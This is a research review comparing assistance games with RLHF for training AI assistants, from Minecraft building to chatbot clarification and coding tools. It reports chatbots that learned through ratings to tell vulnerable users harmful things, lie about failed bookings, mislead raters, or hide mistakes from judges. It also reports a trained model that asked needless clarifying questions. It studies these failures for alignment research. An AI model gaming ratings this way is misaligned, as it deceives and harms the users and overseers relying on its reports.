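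In another test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded this encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from their described personalities and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. To see how ratings can lead to this, suppose most users rate honest advice 8, but a vulnerable 2% rate it 4 and rate encouragement 9. Honest advice for everyone earns an average of 7.92. Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average to 8.02, so the policy with the best ratings treats the two groups differently, and the problem is almost invisible in the average.

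Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the changes.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They also chose how the simulated users would give ratings, so the study can't show how common such behavior would be in practice. It shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit these weaknesses, even if only a few users have them. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, with real raters and lower stakes, which found that language models learned to mislead people.

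In an assistance game where the goal is to book a flight, a false claim of success earns no reward, provided a program can check whether the flight is booked. In MBAG this check is easy because the goal is an exact arrangement of blocks. When designers can't write such a check, they need a person or another model to judge the result, and the assistant may again gain by fooling the judge. The protection against false claims comes from the reliable score, so an RLHF rater who could see the blueprint and every block would also be hard to fool.

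Even an assistant with exactly the right goal may sometimes have a reason to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the players can't see everything, the best assistant sometimes has to give the person less information than it could. It may do this to signal something more important that only it knows, or to find out what the person prefers, though the second reason disappears if the person can tell it directly.

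An assistant may also have a reason to withhold information from a person who makes mistakes. Suppose option X is always better than option Y, by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. The person follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, so she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. If she knows only that X is better by 4 points on average, she picks Y 1.8% of the time and loses 0.07 points on average. If the assistant tells her the exact difference, she picks Y 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7. Her average loss rises to 0.14 points, so an assistant that maximizes her reward would withhold the exact difference.

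Emmons and colleagues call this interference, not deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though she will be less certain. Real users seldom know an assistant's policy that well. An assistance game removes the reward for fooling a rater but doesn't guarantee that the assistant will tell a person everything she might want to know.

### Staying uncertain and sharing the work

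Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that RLHF discourages chatbots from asking questions, because raters judge one response at a time. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A rater gives 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one and 0.3 for asking which meaning is intended. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, so training favors guessing. In an assistance game with MBAG's discount factor, a question earns nothing immediately, but the right answer at the next step is worth 0.95, so asking is better.

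The difference comes from scoring the whole interaction, which RLHF can also do if raters judge complete conversations. It is harder to give the assistant a practice partner that can answer. Abramson and colleagues trained their agent by replaying recorded instructions, and they note that a recording can't reply to a clarifying question. Assistance games address this problem by requiring a human model that responds to the assistant, and RLHF could use the same kind of model.

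MBAG provides only indirect evidence for this advantage. The assistant can't ask questions in words, and Laidlaw and colleagues don't report whether its goal probabilities are accurate. Their videos show it changing its plans after a correction, which suggests that it stays open to new evidence. But mistakes in MBAG have minor consequences, which encourages the assistant to guess. The experiments therefore don't show that it would ask or wait when a wrong guess could have serious consequences.

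The claim that assistance games teach an assistant to complement a person has better support, since AssistanceZero saved the builder 66 actions and the network trained to predict actions saved five. But this comparison doesn't show an advantage over RLHF, which could reward the same behavior. A rater would prefer an assistant that starts at the other end of the wall to one that duplicates the person's work. The assistant also learns to share work only as well as the human model shares it, which is a limitation when that model expects no help.

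Human feedback can also teach an assistant preferences that the assistance game's reward omits. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) argues that the training reward for an AI teammate has to match what its human partners prefer. MBAG's score counts only correct blocks, so the assistant earns the same point for placing a block whether it stays out of the person's way or stands in front of them. A rater could tell the assistant which they prefer, but a designer would have to add that preference to the assistance game's reward.

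### Unequal information

AssistanceZero had far more information to learn from than the imitation baselines. The SFT assistant had nine demonstrations of how to help. AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps, with rewards based on the true blueprint. At every step, it also received the correct block for each of the 1,100 cells. That adds up to about nine billion labels, though most repeat because a house stays the same throughout a game.

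The pretrained network was trained on 10,000 building games, which could contain up to 15 million steps, more than AssistanceZero's training. But its training included no blueprints, no practice at helping, and no feedback on whether its own blocks were right. The difference between 2.9% and 26.0% therefore reflects both the training method and the extra information, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

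The best reply is that the method is meant to use this information. An assistance game can turn blueprints and a simulator into practice at helping, which ordinary imitation cannot do. The blueprints already existed and the simulator took little compute to run, so AssistanceZero needed no extra human effort. Both assistants used the same set of recordings. The SFT assistant imitated the helper in nine of the games, and AssistanceZero practiced with a builder modeled on the people in all 18.

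The information was also not enough by itself. The PPO assistants were trained on the true score too, and some learned to predict the blueprint, but all of them built far less than AssistanceZero did with the same partner. They had fewer training steps, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

This reply supports the practical conclusion that a team with 18 recordings, a collection of house plans and a fast simulator will get a much better assistant from AssistanceZero than from SFT. It doesn't show that AssistanceZero would still produce the better assistant if the other methods could use the same resources.

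A simple baseline could help separate the two effects. Researchers could use the blueprints from the 10,000 simulated games to train a network to predict the finished house. The assistant would then place any block within reach that the network gave a more than 50% chance of being correct. This would involve no reinforcement learning or tree search. If this assistant built nearly a quarter of the house, most of AssistanceZero's lead over SFT would come from the blueprints.

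Researchers could train an RLHF assistant with the same builder for the same number of steps, but replace the true score with a simulated rater's judgments. The rater would see the blueprint and compare pairs of continuations from the same half-built house. Researchers could then test the claim about deception by letting the rater see only the front of the house. An assistant trained on those ratings would lose nothing by leaving the back wall unfinished, while one trained on the true score would lose a point for each missing block.

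## Applying the method to language-model assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper with a proposal for training chatbots in assistance games. Each part of the house-building game gets a counterpart in conversation:

- The actions are chat messages. The human and the assistant take turns until the human ends the conversation, and the state is everything they have written so far.
- The goal $\theta$ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. For a coding assistant, it can be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.
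- A language model plays the human, with the task description as its instructions. Further training on real chat logs could make it more realistic.
- Another language model, which also sees the task description, judges at the end whether the pair completed the task. For code, running the tests replaces this judge.

The assistant trains on the result of the whole conversation, so it should learn to ask for the missing details when a task is too complex to describe in a message or two. If the assistant fools the simulated user, the judge should still give it a low score. If the user can't see the tests, the assistant gains by fixing bugs the user would have missed.

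Laidlaw and colleagues did not try this themselves. Other groups have built most of the parts, often without calling the result an assistance game.

### A simulated user who is too easy to work with

The easiest way to simulate a user is to tell a chatbot to act like one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) tested whether assistants trained with these simulated users are any better with real people.

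A language model read conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT, and summarized what each person wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. During training, a simulated user sees this summary but the assistant doesn't. After at most five exchanges, two judge models, which also see the summary, score the conversation. The training algorithm, GRPO, runs several conversations from the same starting point and makes the replies in the better-scoring ones more likely.

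Suh and colleagues trained four copies of a small assistant (3 billion parameters), changing only the simulated user. Three were role-playing chatbots, and the fourth was a model fine-tuned to write what WildChat users had written. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100, the share of requirements met on WildBench (a benchmark of 1,024 other WildChat conversations, each with a checklist), and how often people preferred the assistant to the untrained one.

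| Simulated user in training | Score with that user | Score with fine-tuned user | WildBench | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 60.9 | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 86.8 | 78.2 | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Role-play with varied personalities | 83.8 | 80.3 | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 82.5 | 82.5 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

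Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that partner by 20 points, from 68.5, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the simulated user, whose messages are more cooperative and predictable than a person's. The judges' scoring may also be at fault, because even with the realistic user they scored this assistant 12 points above the untrained one, an improvement that people apparently didn't notice.

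In the trial, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, and the conversation continued from the one they preferred. This measures which reply people like, whereas the Minecraft trial also measured how much work the assistant saved them. People tested only the weakest of the three role-players, so the more elaborate ones might have helped. WildBench can't reliably show whether they would, because it comes from the same collection as the fine-tuned user's training data and may favor that user.

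A more capable chatbot wasn't a significantly better role-player, but enlarging the fine-tuned user model from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one on WildBench from 68% to 75%. As with human models in games, recordings of real people seem hard to replace. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced this kind of fine-tuned user model, also found that existing assistants did worse with it than with role-players.

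An assistant can learn bad habits from a simulated user that is too cooperative. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user had a hidden instruction and revealed the next part of it whenever the assistant asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The assistant soon asked such vague questions repeatedly, though a real person who had forgotten to mention a requirement would probably answer no. The remedy was to train with a stricter simulated user and keep the cooperative one for testing.

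Two other projects control how much the assistant learns. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) does not change the simulated user but degrades its messages before they reach the assistant, so researchers have both the original and degraded versions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withholds parts of a complete specification and limits how much the assistant can interact with the user.

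### Scoring a reply by what follows it

A clarifying question is worth nothing if the score covers only the reply that contains it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $g$ the user's hidden goal and $f$ a possible continuation, the reward for reply $m$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

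To estimate it, they let the assistant and a simulated user (GPT-4o-mini) continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over, and average the results. The score for a whole conversation is

$$R^* = S(\text{final answer}, \text{reference}) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}$$

$S$ compares the final answer with a reference that the assistant can't see. For code, it is based on the share of tests passed. The middle term penalizes long conversations. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

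In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks about such choices. When only these replies are scored, both get zero for correctness, because one program is wrong and the other reply contains no program. The trained model's reply scores clearly higher once the next two turns are included, because its question leads to a correct program.

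Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and report task performance 18.5% higher than the best baseline, which was the same model instructed to ask questions. That figure is an average of relative gains, and the baseline scores were low. The share of code tests passed rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on math problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The score for engagement rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the document-writing task. But engagement was part of the training reward, and it doesn't depend on the user's goal. Under the formula as printed, the most engaging conversation gets as much reward from the engagement term as a perfect answer gets from $S$. To that extent, Wu and colleagues are no longer training the assistant in an assistance game.

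The training also made the model ask for clarification too often. On a set of questions it hadn't trained on, it answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%, though it also asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

In a trial, 201 people each wrote a document with the untrained model, the model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. The paper reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, which matches the percentage-point gap between the share of people who rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10 with the trained model (56.9%) and with the untrained one (39.3%). These percentages fit 33 of 58 people and 24 of 61, which would make the difference statistically borderline (p ≈ 0.055, two-sided). According to Microsoft's *CollabLLM* summary, the trained model's average rating for document quality was only 0.12 points above the best baseline's on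 a ten-point scale. People finished about two minutes sooner with the trained model, but one complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

GPT-4o-mini played the role of a user, and training with that kind of role-playing chatbot didn't help in Suh and colleagues' trial. The two trials don't contradict each other, because they used different rewards, models and measures. Together, though, they give only weak evidence that training with a role-playing chatbot helps real people.

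### Letting the simulated user give the score

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) takes the assistant's reward from the simulated user instead of a separate judge. Before each of its messages, the simulated user writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply. The evaluation includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the assistant followed the instructions. The rating is used as the reward.

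WildChat doesn't record what its users thought, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write evaluations for 238,636 user turns and trained the simulated user on them. They then compared its ratings with real people's ratings of 909 conversations. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the model's size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models. The simulated user's ratings are still only a rough guide to what people think.

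Naous and colleagues used the ratings to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, it met 28.8% of the WildBench requirements. It met 41.1% after training with an external judge and 41.4% after training on the simulated user's ratings, a difference well within the variation between test runs. But training on the simulated user's ratings took less than half the computation. The gain from a realistic user was smaller than in Suh and colleagues' study. With the same external judge, an assistant trained with a role-playing user met 39.8% of the requirements, and one trained with an ordinary fine-tuned user met 40.6%. Naous and colleagues didn't test any of these assistants with people.

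Naous and colleagues deliberately restrict the simulated user's thoughts to things a real user could notice. This makes the simulated user more realistic, but it gives up one of the main advantages of the original proposal, because an assistant that hides a mistake from the user can earn a good rating, just as it can when it trains on real users' ratings.

Showing a judge the goal doesn't fully solve this problem either, because the judge must also be able to check the result. Suh and colleagues' judges saw only the conversation and a short summary of the goal, which give far less information than a blueprint and a finished house. An assistant can also learn a judge's preferences, so Suh and colleagues used different judges for WildBench than for training.

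### An exact score and a price for questions

A known correct answer is harder to fool. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, used questions that have several possible meanings, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The simulated user knows which meaning is intended. The assistant can answer directly, give an answer for each meaning, or first ask one question. Its reward is

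$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words}$$

Accuracy, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer. The penalties $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary between conversations, and the assistant is told them at the start of each.

During training, Berant and colleagues average each action sequence's reward over all the meanings before picking the best sequence, so a guess that happens to be right for one meaning doesn't score better than a question that works for all of them. CollabLLM's tasks each have a single reference answer, so a lucky guess can outscore a sensible question. The same kind of noise hindered PPO in MBAG.

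The table shows the results for questions about financial documents, which the simulated user couldn't see.

| Assistant | Accuracy, ambiguous | Asked | Accuracy, clear | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 52.3 | 0% | 71.5 | 0% |
| Always asks first | 62.7 | 100% | 68.9 | 100% |
| Trained | 65.7 | 43% | 79.5 | 21% |

Always asking for clarification improves accuracy on ambiguous questions by about 10 points, so asking is worthwhile on average when the penalty for it is 2 points but not when it is 20. The trained assistant asked less often as the penalty rose, even at penalties it hadn't seen in training. An untrained model with the same instructions didn't adjust in this way. Training also improved the answers to clear questions, so not all of the gain comes from asking at the right time.

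A designer can directly represent an impatient user with the penalty for asking a question. But the experiment allowed only one question per conversation and used only simulated users.

### Keeping a changing list of goals

All these systems fix the goal before the conversation starts. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out that people often work out what they want as they talk. Someone shopping for cake ingredients may decide on a vanilla cake for 12 and later add that it can't contain dairy. Their open-universe assistance game replaces the single $\theta$ with a set of goals $\{\theta_t^i\}$ that can change at every step $t$. The reward is the number of current goals the pair have satisfied.

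Their method, GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), keeps several candidate sets of goals in plain English. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In one version, it compares the sets two at a time. The more likely set gets two win points and the other two loss points. If both are equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both are equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. With $\alpha$ now standing for win points and $\beta$ for loss points, a set's score is

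$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

A set that wins two comparisons, ties one as equally likely and loses one has 5 win points and 2 loss points, for a score of 0.71. GOOD acts on sets with a high score and a low variance, and can ask about the others.

These scores rank the goals but aren't probabilities. If the model judges the only two candidates equally likely, each scores 1, whereas each would have a probability of 50%. The variance also falls as the model makes more comparisons, so GOOD's confidence can increase even if the person has said nothing new.

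Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among the candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking the model directly for the likeliest one worked at most 63% of the time. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as without the method, so the hard part is thinking of the right goal.

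In simulated grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it. Choosing the best of several versions after the fact favors GOOD. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, but that measure penalizes any system that doesn't display its goals.

GOOD works entirely by prompting, so no assistant has learned to act on its lists of goals. Training like MindZero's, which rewards a model for guesses that explain a person's behavior, could improve the goals it proposes. Training the assistant itself on the number of satisfied goals could teach it to raise its score by persuading people to want more things that are easy to provide.

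### A coding assistant that learns from edits

CodeAssist, a prototype from the company Gensyn, applies the idea to programming. The user solves short practice problems from the website LeetCode in an editor on their own computer. A small model decides when and how to help, and a language model, Qwen2.5, writes the code. After a session, the small model trains on what the user kept, corrected or deleted, while Qwen2.5 stays unchanged.

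Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* presents CodeAssist as an early demonstration of assistance games but reports no measured results. It promises technical reports and warns users that the assistant may be clumsy at first.

Training only the small model is sensible, because a few sessions with one person can't teach a large model much. But the user's edits are a weaker training signal than hidden tests would be. Gensyn argues that learning from edits avoids the misleading feedback people sometimes give when they rate answers. However, a user who misses a bug will keep the faulty line, and the assistant will learn that the line was good. CodeAssist can run each program against tests, but Gensyn doesn't say in the announcement whether the results affect the training.

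### Training without tree search

None of these assistants uses tree search. CollabLLM comes closest, since it simulates what might follow a reply, but only to compute the reward. Its simulated user is also given the true goal, whereas AssistanceZero has to predict the goal during search.

Search may matter less in conversation than in MBAG. Assistants trained with PPO soon stopped building there, but a language model can already give useful replies before this training begins. Conversations are also much shorter, with five exchanges in Suh and colleagues' study compared with up to 1,500 steps in MBAG.

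A chat assistant's possible replies are practically unlimited, so a search would have to choose among a few drafts or types of reply. Berant and colleagues' assistant has only four possible sequences of actions, few enough to compare them all without a tree search. Search would also suit CodeAssist's small model, which selects how to help while another model generates the wording. AssistanceZero built just as much of the house when tested without search, so a chatbot might need search only in training and could then reply at normal speed. No published experiment appears to compare chat assistants trained with and without search.

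### How much of the recipe exists

| System | Hidden goal | User during training | Source of reward | Tried by people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | A document, program or math answer | Role-playing model | Reference answer, length, engagement | Yes, 201 |
| Suh and colleagues | Short summary of an intent | Role-playing or fine-tuned model | Judges that see the summary | Yes, 283 |
| Naous and colleagues | Short summary of an intent | Role-playing or fine-tuned model | A judge, or the user's own rating | No |
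| Berant and colleagues | One of several meanings | Role-playing model | Correct answer minus costs | No |
| GOOD | A simulated person's preferences | No training | – | No |
| CodeAssist | How the user likes to work | The real user | Lines kept, corrected or deleted | No results reported |

Suh and colleagues have applied the method to a chat assistant on a small scale. They trained the assistant over whole conversations with a simulated user modeled on real people, and the judges could see a goal that the assistant couldn't. People preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 58% of the time. But they didn't test whether it deceives people less than an assistant trained with RLHF, even though reducing deception was a main reason for proposing the method.

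The coding version is less complete. CollabLLM was trained on hidden tests, but its trial with people covered only writing, so there is no evidence yet that this training helps people program. No one appears to have applied AssistanceZero itself to conversation, using a network to predict the user's goal and next message and a search to plan with those predictions.
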